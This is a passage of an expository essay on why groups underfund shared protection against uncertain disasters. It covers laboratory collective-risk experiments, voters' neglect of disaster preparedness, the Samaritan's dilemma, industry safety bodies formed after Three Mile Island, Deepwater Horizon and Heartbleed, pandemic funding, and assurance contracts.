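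An uncertain threshold also made pledges less reliable. When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged 15.8 chips each on average, slightly more than the 14.7 pledged by players who knew the threshold, but they bought only about half of what they pledged. They still bought some, although the theory predicted they would buy none. About a third of them bought exactly ten chips, probably because the ten cheap chips cost only 1 euro in total.

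Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Let X be each player's loss, R the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, c the price of an expensive chip and b its return to each player. One more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/R, so buying it pays if X/R + b is greater than c. This gives a dividing line:

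R = X/(c − b) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

If the range is narrower than a critical width, each player has a reason to contribute as long as the others do, but if it is wider, each is better off leaving the expensive chips to others. The experiment tested five ranges with the same midpoint, using ten groups for each.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledge |
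|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Every group in the third row suffered the loss. Only the differences across the dividing line were significant. The two papers report identical figures for the treatments they share, so these are probably the same groups and shouldn't count as two independent tests.

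The line's position depends on the prices. If each player stood to lose 150 euros instead of 15, the line would be at about 158 chips under the formula, and even the widest range in the table would be narrow enough for cooperation. A group facing a very large loss may therefore tolerate much more doubt about how much protection it needs than these students could.

### When nobody knows the odds

These students knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but people building a real defence often lack even that information. Economists call known odds "risk" and unknown odds "ambiguity". *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared the two. It used the six-player, ten-round game with 40 euros each, but let players propose a group target before rounds one and six. A group that fell short of the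 threshold was certain to lose 90 per cent of its remaining money.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was 120 euros. Ten more knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of 20 from 0 to 240. For the last ten groups, the experimenters sent a participant to another room to distribute 52 balls among the same 13 values however they liked, without telling them why. A ball drawn at the end set the threshold, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

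The groups contributed 121 euros on average when they knew the threshold, 101 when they knew only the odds and 83 when they knew neither. The first figure is significantly higher than the other two, but the difference between those two was not significant when Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for the groups' first proposals and first-round payments.

Lower payments were not necessarily a mistake. A group could make itself completely safe from an uncertain threshold only by paying 240 euros, which would leave nothing to protect. The best total for a group that knew the odds was 100 euros, almost exactly what those groups paid. Players who cared only about their own earnings would have paid a total of 40 euros or less, so players cooperated much more than self-interest predicts.

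Under ambiguity, results varied widely. One group paid 26 euros in total and another paid 118, after paying 6 and 14 euros respectively in the first round. First-round payments were strongly correlated with later ones under both risk (0.72) and ambiguity (0.78), but under ambiguity the groups' proposals were poor predictors of what they later paid. Unlike a proposal, an early payment costs money, which shows that the payer is serious. Afterwards, 40 per cent of players under ambiguity said they had paid less than planned because others paid little, compared with only 3 per cent when the threshold was known.

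Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early, credible commitment helps a group cope with uncertainty. The players' explanations support this, but the experimenters didn't control who paid early. A group that happened to contain generous people would pay more in the first round and in every later round, even if no player influenced another.

### New information halfway through

The value of waiting depends on getting useful information in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested what happens when such information arrives mid-game. They recruited 240 people on an Australian campus and gave them 40 dollars each. Ten groups knew from the start that the threshold was 120 dollars. The other 30 began knowing only that it lay between 0 and 240 dollars. After round five, ten of these groups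 unexpectedly learned that it lay between 84 and 156 dollars, and another ten that it lay between 108 and 132.

| Information about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| 0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to 84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to 108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the less precise one did not. The chance of avoiding the loss rose from 42 to 61 per cent. This improvement was not significant, though with only ten groups in each condition the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the 132 dollars, or 22 dollars per player, that would have made them safe. On average, the groups fell short by about 1.30 dollars per player.

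Uncertainty looks less destructive here than in the chip experiments, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of success. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that playing over several rounds softens the effect, though they caution that the studies differ in other ways. Much of the gap may be explained by one such difference, which is that the threshold here can be as low as zero. Every dollar therefore adds some protection, and 101 out of 240 gives a 42 per cent chance, whereas the first 100 chips in the chip game added none.

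### When the end date is uncertain

A threshold sets how much a group must pay, but the towns disagreed about when the flood would come. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment on uncertain timing, reported in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*. They ran the six-player game with 246 participants in Brussels, most of them students, and did not mention climate change. Each player received 40 units worth 75 cents each. The target was always 120 units, and a group that missed it faced a 90 per cent risk of losing its remaining money.

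For 12 groups, the game ended after round ten. For 14 groups, the computer rolled a virtual die after round eight and every later round, with a one-in-three chance of ending the game each time. For the remaining 15 groups, the rolls began after round six, with a one-in-five chance of ending the game each time. All three versions lasted ten rounds on average. The experimenters told the players this and required them to pass a test on the rules before starting.

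The die set a known hazard rate, the chance that the game would end in a given round. It was zero in the early rounds, then one-third per round in the milder version and one-fifth in the stronger one. A group that paid 12 units a round would reach the target in round ten, but the game had a 56 per cent chance of stopping before then in the milder version and 59 per cent in the stronger one. To be certain of reaching the target in time, a group had to pay 15 units a round in the milder version and 20 in the stronger one. Together, the six players could pay at most 24 units a round.

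| | Ends at round 10 | May end from round 8 | May end from round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Players in those groups who paid less than 20 | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| Players who paid exactly 20 | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| Players who paid more than 20 | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| Correlation with the others' previous payments | −0.08 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

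Players paid earlier when they did not know the end date, and the more uncertain it was, the more they paid in the first five rounds. With a fixed date, groups paid about 12 units a round, with a slight drop after round five and a recovery in round ten. The successful ones reached the target only in the last round. With an uncertain date, successful groups reached it by about round eight on average. This was just early enough to be safe when the uncertainty was milder, but too late when it was stronger and the game could end two rounds sooner. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think players hesitated to pay even more at the start because they couldn't be sure the others would do the same. In the study's preprint, the researchers call the shift towards early payment significant but give no test statistic for it.

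The fall in the success rate from 67 to 47 per cent could easily be due to chance. A chi-square test in the preprint by Fernández Domingos and colleagues gives a p-value of 0.50, so a difference at least this large would arise about half the time if the uncertain date had no effect. Three more successes among the 15 groups facing an uncertain date would have closed the gap. These groups also had bad luck with the die, which ended 13 of their 15 games before round ten, when about nine would be expected to end that early. The experiment does not establish that an uncertain date makes groups fail more often, but with so few groups it can't rule out a substantial effect either.

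Payments also became more unequal. The share of players in successful groups who paid exactly 20 units fell from 44 per cent with a fixed date to 19 per cent when the date was most uncertain. A chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.01, but this overstates the evidence because the test treats the six members of a group as independent when they were reacting to one another. Groups could still reach the target, but more members of the successful groups relied on others to pay more.

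The clearest statistical result is that players in successful groups with an uncertain date reciprocated, tending to pay more after the others had paid more. These correlations were highly significant, and they did not appear with a fixed date or in groups that failed. Everyone in these games paid a lot early and less later, which could produce such a pattern without reciprocity, but the link remained in a regression that controlled for the half of the game, the money already collected and the player's own last payment.

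Fernández Domingos and colleagues say that reciprocity appears necessary for success under an uncertain date. It is equally possible that players are more willing to match one another when their group is doing well. A computer model in the same study, in which simulated players copy whichever strategies earn the most, offers a reason why reciprocity might spread. Always paying 2 units is stable when the date is fixed. When the date is highly uncertain, that strategy is no longer stable, and reciprocal players become the most common contributors. However, the researchers chose the model's strategies to match what they had seen in the laboratory, so the model explains their results but does not independently confirm them.

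### Why an uncertain date did not cause delay

The vague deadline in this game made people pay sooner rather than put off paying, and the rules explain why. A unit paid in round one cost the same as a unit paid in round ten, since the players earned no interest on money they held back and had no reason to discount a loss a few minutes away. By waiting, they could learn how much the others would pay, but nothing new about the die.

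The players could also remove the timing risk without paying more in total, because paying twenty units each within six rounds protected them no matter when the game ended. When the threshold is uncertain, players have to pay more for each increase in safety, which helps explain why that kind of uncertainty was so much more harmful in the chip experiments.

Above all, although nobody knew when the game would end, everybody knew the odds and knew that the others knew them. Real parties often dispute the odds. Suppose three of the six players fear the game will end after round six, while the other three are convinced it will last 20 rounds and see no reason to pay yet. The worried players can pay at most 12 units a round between them, or 72 by round six. They could reach 120 on their own only in round ten, by giving away everything they had. Fernández Domingos and colleagues did not test such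 a disagreement, so their finding that people pay early applies to cases where the date is uncertain and everyone agrees on the odds.

Delay is a more natural response when everyone knows the date of the disaster. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite theoretical models in which players should hold back their payments if they know when disaster will strike. Interim deadlines may help when the date is known. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment by Milinski's group, in which players had to reach a lower target by the middle of the game as well as the final one. Payments rose towards the interim deadline, dropped sharply after it and then rose again, and groups became modestly more likely to reach the final target.

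### Rich and poor players

In all of these games the players start as equals. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, in which the software made three of the six players pay the maximum for three rounds and the other three pay nothing. When the players could choose for themselves, those who still had most of their money kept paying much less than those who had been forced to pay. Groups did far better if players could make non-binding pledges in rounds four and seven. The richer players used the pledges to signal that they would make up the difference, and the poorer players trusted them enough to keep paying.

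Other experimenters have made players unequal from the start. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave its six players between 20 and 60 euros each and found that they shared the burden unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* likewise reports that poor players contributed disproportionately. A small, worried town with less to spare than its neighbours might therefore end up paying more than its wealth would suggest.

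In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects did better, even in culturally mixed groups. The improvement came from cooperative players, who kept paying for longer when their group fell behind. Communication did not change how genuine free riders behaved. Talking may therefore reassure a town that is afraid of paying alone, but it is unlikely to persuade one that is counting on others to pay.

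### From students to firms and states

The sums in these experiments were small. A player in Brussels could keep at most 30 euros, plus a 2.50-euro fee for turning up. It is hard to say whether larger stakes would make people more careful or more tempted to let others pay. In the theory of the dividing line, only the ratio of the loss to the price of preventing it matters, so its prediction should carry over to larger sums better than any success rate.

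Most of the players were students. The Australian experiment, which largely confirmed the earlier results on thresholds, recruited from a pool that included university staff, and its participants were aged 17 to 56, but all came from one campus. Firms and governments employ analysts to work out what a payment is worth to them, and may follow their incentives more closely than students do. If so, they might contribute less and do worse than the students, who bought 77 chips on average under an uncertain threshold even though buying none was in their self-interest.

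The players also used money the experimenters had just given them, and they weren't accountable to anyone. A manager who pays for common protection has to justify the expense to shareholders and may be at a disadvantage against a competitor who doesn't pay. In the game, contributors aren't harmed when another player finishes with more money. Because the game takes place in a single session, it also leaves out discounting, elections and changes of management, which are among the strongest reasons for delay outside the laboratory.

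The experiments also made cooperation harder than it needs to be, because the players, unlike states and firms, were anonymous, could not sign contracts and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so each country had a reason to join as long as enough others did, whatever it believed about the date or size of the danger.

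## Why payment often waits for a disaster

Elections, shareholders and the hope of being rescued can all lead a government or a firm to delay payment, even when the benefits outweigh the cost. The experiments did not include elections or shareholders.

### Costs that people see and benefits that they don't

Many protections leave no trace when they work, unlike a flood barrier, where the water at least leaves a high-water mark. If retraining a reactor's operators prevents an accident, the reactor looks like any other. Before 1 January 2000, firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on the day, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small.

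Office-holders also leave. Suppose the mayor of one of the five towns expects a flood once in 10 years, but counts only floods that would strike while she is in office. With T years left, a barrier that stands from today is worth

53.3 × (1 − e^(−0.15T))

million euros to her, instead of the full 53.3. With four years left that is 24, so she would still pay the town's share of 20. With three years left it is 19, and she would refuse. If the barrier takes five years to build, it is worth nothing to her in either case. Even a mayor who has four years and gets the barrier at once has only a one-in-three chance of a flood during her term, so two out of three such mayors would leave office having spent 20 million with nothing to point to.

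Managers of firms have similar reasons to wait. The economists John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 American financial executives for a paper published in 2005. Roughly 80 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Contributions to a shared safety measure are at least as easy to cut as maintenance, since the firm's own plant keeps running without them.

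### What American voters reward

If voters valued protection enough, a mayor could gain votes by building flood defenses even if no flood came. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward politicians for protection. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They then compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better when it had spent more there.

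Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness did not. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness was slightly below zero. The federal government also spent much more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

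Healy and Malhotra also estimated that when a county received 1 per cent more preparedness money over two election cycles, its disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 per cent lower. Nationally, a 1 per cent increase would cost $6.7 million and prevent $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because defences outlast a single cycle, they then added later savings, assuming a 4 per cent interest rate and defences that lose 6 per cent of their effect each year. This raised the total to about $15 for each dollar spent.

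That figure is widely quoted but imprecise. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the saving in one cycle. The figure is also an average over the projects the government funded. If the government funded the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less, a limitation acknowledged in the study. Even the bottom of the range is above $1, so the evidence that the government spent too little is stronger than the evidence for the $15 figure. *Pandemic Preparedness* (Weller and Jamieson, 2022) cites earlier estimates of $4 to $14, but these measure savings in response spending, not in damage.

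Voters may have ignored preparedness partly because it is a public good, as well as because it comes before a disaster. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Grants for clearing debris, for example, won none, and only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending goes to individuals. The data gave little support to the explanation that voters have short memories or credit the wrong president. Voters rewarded relief from three years before an election about as much as relief from the final year, and they responded no better to preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

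Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't want prevention. In two large national surveys, they found that most Americans supported more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief and favoured candidates who pursued it. Support persisted when they told respondents that prevention would mean higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and people who distrusted the government also supported it. They also found that state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

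The two sides sometimes interpret the same numbers differently. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), the political scientist Michael Bechtel and a colleague set out to explain why voters oppose long-term preparedness. But when they asked people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Gilens and colleagues take this as evidence of support, since the government devotes a far smaller share to it.

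Both findings can be true, because people can tell a survey they want prevention and still vote on the spending they notice. Relief arrives while cameras are still at the scene, but few voters hear about a widened culvert. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would give them little reason to publicise prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials should feel emboldened to spend more.

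Officials have some reason to be cautious about that advice. People who support a tax in a survey don't have to pay it, and politicians tend to put measures on the ballot when they expect them to pass. Later studies have confirmed that relief wins votes, but most did not measure prevention spending, so the more surprising 2009 finding, that voters don't reward prevention, still rests largely on the original data. One programme suggests that publicity helps. In the late 1990s, the federal government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for well-advertised local preparedness projects. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes.

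### The Samaritan's dilemma

Disaster relief also weakens the motive to prepare. James Buchanan, the economist who wrote on clubs, described this problem in his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma". ProMarket explains that economists use the term for cases where a benevolent party gives money to people in need, and those people then do less to help themselves. *The Political Economy of Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma* argues that the essay follows from his earlier work on cooperation and free riding.

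Before a flood, a national government wants towns to believe it won't help them if they fail to prepare. After the flood, people are homeless, and helping them is better than leaving them homeless, whether or not their towns prepared. The towns can foresee this, so they ignore the government's threat to withhold help.

Suppose the government will cover two-thirds of any flood loss. The barrier is then worth 17.8 million to each town instead of 53.3 million, so a town will refuse to pay its share of 20 million. The five towns together would value the barrier at 89 million, so they would not pay 100 million for it even if they cooperated perfectly. They would break even if relief covered 62.5 per cent of losses. American towns may not be far from that level. Healy and Malhotra calculate that federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents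 before the 2004 election.

In this example the government would save money by building the barrier, because the relief it can expect to pay has a present value of 178 million. A government that weighs costs as a single owner would would build it, but one that gains votes from flood relief and none from prevention has less reason to.

Most evidence on whether rescue discourages preparation comes from foreign aid. Cohen and Werker (2004), in *Towards an Understanding of the Root Causes of Forced Migration*, used a model and case studies to argue that international aid makes governments more likely to underinvest in prevention. But aid can also pay for preparation, so its net effect could go either way. *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma*, a World Bank working paper, examined storms, floods and earthquakes between 1980 and 2002 and found that aid crowded out preparation for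 storms, while the results for floods and earthquakes were mixed. The paper inferred preparation from death tolls, which also depend on poverty, housing and the strength of the storm, so although the incentive is clear in theory, its size is uncertain.

A government could promise aid only to towns that had prepared, but keeping that promise would mean refusing to help people in unprepared towns after a disaster.

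### Four measures that followed disasters

In each of the following cases, the parties at risk went years without a shared measure, then agreed on one within months of a disaster.

| Disaster | Shared measure | Time until the commitment | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, March 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | 9 months | All US nuclear operators |
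| Indian Ocean tsunami, December 2004 | Regional warning system | 6 months | Coastal states and foreign donors |
| Deepwater Horizon blowout, April 2010 | Marine Well Containment Company | 3 months | Four oil companies, later ten |
| Heartbleed software flaw, April 2014 | Core Infrastructure Initiative | 17 days | Twelve technology firms, later more |

People knew about the general danger in all of these cases. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed about 230,000 people, many of them in Sri Lanka and India, where the waves arrived about two hours after the earthquake. The Indian Ocean had no warning system like the one Pacific countries had shared since 1965, even though waves from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had killed some 36,000 people. In 1998 the Thai meteorologist Smith Dharmasaroja warned that a tsunami could strike his country's southwest coast, and in 2003 the Australian seismologist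 Phil Cummins urged the international body that ran the Pacific system to extend it to the Indian Ocean.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which escaped damage because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned in an internal memo that the same mistake could uncover the core at a plant running at higher power. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

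Oil companies had seen a well blow out in the Gulf of Mexico in 1979, when Ixtoc I, in about 50 metres of water, began a leak that lasted more than nine months. By 2010 they were drilling in 1,500 metres of water without equipment ready to cap a well at that depth. When the Deepwater Horizon's well blew out that year, BP, which operated it, took 87 days to stop the leak.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used for encryption. A missing check let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Nobody publicly reported the problem for two years after the flaw was released, but anyone who looked could have seen how few people maintained OpenSSL, which had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

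Among those who declined to pay, the Indian Ocean governments seem the most likely to have sincerely doubted that protection was worth the money. Tsunamis as large as the one in 2004 come centuries apart there, while cyclones and disease killed people every year. Their judgement is still hard to defend. India later built a warning centre for about $30 million. If its warnings would save 50,000 lives once in 500 years, the centre would save an average of 100 lives a year, though a poor country might have saved more by spending the same money on vaccines. Some of the resistance had little to do with how likely a tsunami was, as officials in Thailand worried that talk of tsunamis would frighten tourists.

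The technology firms are closer to pure free riders. They depended on OpenSSL, could easily have afforded to support it and had no reason to think the work was unnecessary. Each could use the program without paying and assume that somebody else was checking the code.

The nuclear operators and oil companies each spent heavily on their own safety but had little reason to count the harm that an accident of theirs would do to the rest of their industry. US law also limited an offshore operator's liability for economic damage from a spill to $75 million, on top of clean-up costs. When Congress questioned five oil companies in June 2010, it found that their spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico were nearly identical and that several discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there.

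The disasters mainly changed what each party stood to lose by not paying. Experts learned fairly little from them about the hazard rate. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators saw that one careless utility could turn regulators and the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

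The US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in May 2010. That July, during the suspension, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell pledged $1 billion for a containment system. In November the regulator began requiring companies to show that they had access to such equipment before drilling in deep water. A company that refused to contribute could no longer get permission to drill, so part of a public good became a club good. Companies outside the group could pay for access well by well or join a rival scheme.

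The technology firms acted because they were embarrassed and the price was low. No regulator forced them to. The first twelve members of the non-profit Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative each promised $100,000 a year for three years, for a total of $3.6 million.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has lasted more than 45 years. Its members pay dues and lend it experienced staff, who inspect one another's plants and report privately to the chief executives. The industry's property insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, which gives careless operators a financial reason to act on its findings. Operators also share liability for accidents under separate arrangements. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, but federal regulation became stricter over the same period, so INPO can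 claim only part of the credit.

The Marine Well Containment Company has also lasted, and it keeps its equipment ready on the Gulf coast. Both organisations have members whose licence to operate, or its cost, depends on continued protection.

The tsunami system had weaker support. India and Australia built and maintained national centres that now serve the whole region. Germany paid for much of Indonesia's system, including buoys that detect tsunamis at sea, but Indonesia did not maintain the buoys, and by 2012 none was working. When a tsunami struck the city of Palu in 2018, the head of public information at the country's disaster agency blamed the buoys' failure on a lack of money for upkeep. Donors had paid for equipment, which was a visible form of aid, and left the running costs to a government with more urgent expenses.

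The donations improved OpenSSL as the donors had intended. Within two years the project had four full-time developers, two of them paid by the initiative, and had fixed many older faults. The initiative also paid for work on other neglected programs, but its founders had never promised to support all the free software they relied on. In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation.

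Heartbleed had persuaded firms to repair the program that failed, but the reason for its neglect applied to thousands of others. The next shocks came from programs that had received less attention. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that volunteers maintained. A few months later the new foundation published a two-year plan that would cost about $150 million, and companies initially pledged about $30 million. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had spent more than two years winning the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, to plant a back door in it. In September 2025 the organisations that distribute much of the world's open-source code complained in a joint statement that a few donors still paid most of the cost.

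### Pandemics and the return of neglect

If a disaster makes people pay only for a while, protection will decay until the next one. After a hurricane in 1965, the federal government began to strengthen New Orleans's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, according to Healy and Malhotra, 30 per cent of residents named flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters named them as the top priority. The difference between the two questions is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

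Funding for pandemic preparedness has more than once risen after a crisis and then fallen. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress sharply increased grants that help state and local governments prepare for health emergencies, to more than $900 million a year. By 2019, just before COVID-19, the grants had fallen below $700 million, even before adjusting for inflation.

After COVID-19, governments set up the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, to pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries. Its stated purpose is to break "the cycle of panic and neglect" (Pandemic Fund, 2026). The fund opened in November 2022 and raised $2 billion in its first year, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund eyes $2B funding target to kick-start new strategic plan*. It then asked for another $2 billion over two years. Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures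 nearly half of its $2 billion target* reports that these new pledges had reached $982 million by an event in Brazil, about two years after the fund's launch.

Those two sums come to just under $3 billion. In June 2026, the Pandemic Fund still reported total pledges of nearly $3 billion from 28 contributors, so it seems to have gained little since the event in Brazil. That averages about $0.8 billion a year since its launch. In 2022, the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year from international sources, roughly thirteen times that average.

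Countries asked the Pandemic Fund for more than six times the money available over its first three rounds, according to the fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026). These requests overstate need if countries asked for extra because they expected to get only part of it. In February 2026 the fund awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, bringing its total to $1.4 billion for 67 projects in 128 countries (Pandemic Fund, 2026). The progress report also says that the grants have "unlocked" more than $10 billion from governments and other lenders, but some of them would presumably have spent the money anyway.

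Other budgets are shrinking. Health aid is projected to be more than 25 per cent lower in 2030 than in 2024 (cited in Cullinan 2026, *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly*). US states and localities have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025 (Abramsky 2026, *Experts Sound the Alarm*). The draft declaration for a UN meeting in September 2026 calls the world "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations 2026, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*), yet many leaders have little appetite for acting on that judgement (Cullinan 2026, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*).

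Protection that is also useful in ordinary years may be easier to keep, because more people notice when a clinic closes than when a government cuts a stockpile. Rwanda had its first outbreak of Marburg virus in 2024 and controlled it within three months, with community health workers screening more than 9.5 million people. In KT Press' *Rwanda Uses Marburg Experience to Make Case for Pandemic Preparedness* (2026), the country's prime minister attributes the response's success to clinics, laboratories and health workers that Rwanda already used for everyday care.

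### A hazard that found a payer before a disaster

Asteroids about a kilometre or more across are large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and they strike the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. No such impact has occurred in recorded history, but in 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years. It reached the goal around 2010.

The United States could justify funding the asteroid search without contributions from anyone else. A catalogue of asteroids is a best-shot good, since one good catalogue serves everyone, and for most of that period the search cost only about $4 million a year. Suppose an impact that would kill a quarter of humanity happens once every 500,000 years on average. In a country of 280 million people, that averages 140 deaths a year. American agencies value a prevented death at several million dollars, so complete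 protection would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the United States alone. Even if a warning had only a one-in-ten chance of averting the impact, the search would be worth far more than it cost. In Olson's terms, this made the world a privileged group, one in which a single member gains enough to pay for the good alone.

NASA could also report each year how much closer it was to the goal, without waiting for an impact. Astronomers estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered from how often their surveys pick up asteroids that are already known. If nine out of ten detections are repeats, they have found roughly nine-tenths of the total.

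Most importantly, once the search has established an asteroid's orbit, astronomers can usually calculate whether it will hit the Earth in the next century and, if so, when. The five towns could pay for a survey, but it would only narrow down the odds of a flood. The search also doesn't hurt anyone's business.

Asteroids are only a partial exception, because dramatic events helped here too. In July 1994, astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth, and within days a congressional committee asked NASA to plan a search. Spending rose again after a much smaller object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. Having a willing payer also did not guarantee enough money. In 2005 Congress gave NASA the much harder task of finding 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but for years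 it provided little extra money. NASA had found fewer than half of them by the deadline.

### The refusals that nobody remembers

These cases exaggerate how often it is a mistake to refuse, because historians write about the warnings before a tsunami or a meltdown but rarely about a costly protection that somebody turned down and nobody ever needed.

A calculation with the river towns suggests how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 groups of towns decline to build barriers. Eighty are on rivers that flood on average once in 100 years, where a barrier costs more than it is worth, so they are right to refuse. The other twenty are on rivers that flood on average once in 10 years, and they are wrong to refuse. After 20 years, about 17 of the groups that were wrong will have had a flood, but so will about 14 or 15 of those that were right. Someone who studies only the groups that flooded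 will find that more than half were wrong to refuse, although only one in five of all the groups were. The error is larger still if that person assumes that every refusal followed by a flood was a mistake.

Unnecessary protective measures leave some record when they cause harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks because it feared a swine flu pandemic. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disease. Officials had acted early on an uncertain warning, as critics of delay usually recommend, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

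In each of the four disasters, the same parties refused to pay before the event and paid soon after it, so these cases are good evidence about how payment starts. They are little help in estimating how many refusals are unwise. For that, a researcher would have to take all the protections people proposed in a given year, including the ones that now look foolish, and judge each refusal on what was known at the time.

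## Voluntary ways to share the cost

The organiser of a voluntary scheme can't make anyone pay, but can often change both what happens to a party's money if the others hold back and what a party loses by refusing.

### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

In an assurance contract, each party promises a sum, and the organiser collects the money only if the promises reach a target. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way. For the barrier, the organiser could ask each of the five towns to pledge 20 million euros, and collect only if all five agree. Without a refund, a town needed at least a 38 per cent chance that its payment would decide the outcome to make paying worthwhile, because it could lose the 20 million. Under the contract, it loses nothing if the others refuse, so any chance is enough.

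*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) points out that such a contract removes the fear of paying for nothing, but removes free riding only if the project needs everyone to contribute. It would not remove free riding for a barrier that four pledges of 25 could fund.

Requiring all five pledges does not guarantee success either. If two or more towns refuse, no single town can save the project by accepting, so none has a reason to switch. Of the 32 possible combinations of acceptances and refusals, 27 are Nash equilibria, and 26 of those leave the river without a barrier. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a group of 25.

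Most of these equilibria look fragile, since pledging costs nothing. But suppose a town has to spend half a million on lawyers' fees and council time to prepare a pledge. It should then pledge only if there is at least a 1.5 per cent chance that all the others will. If it has four neighbours who decide independently, each must be about 35 per cent likely to pledge. If it has 99, each must be about 96 per cent likely, and a little pessimism would be enough to stop the project.

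### Paying pledgers when the target is missed

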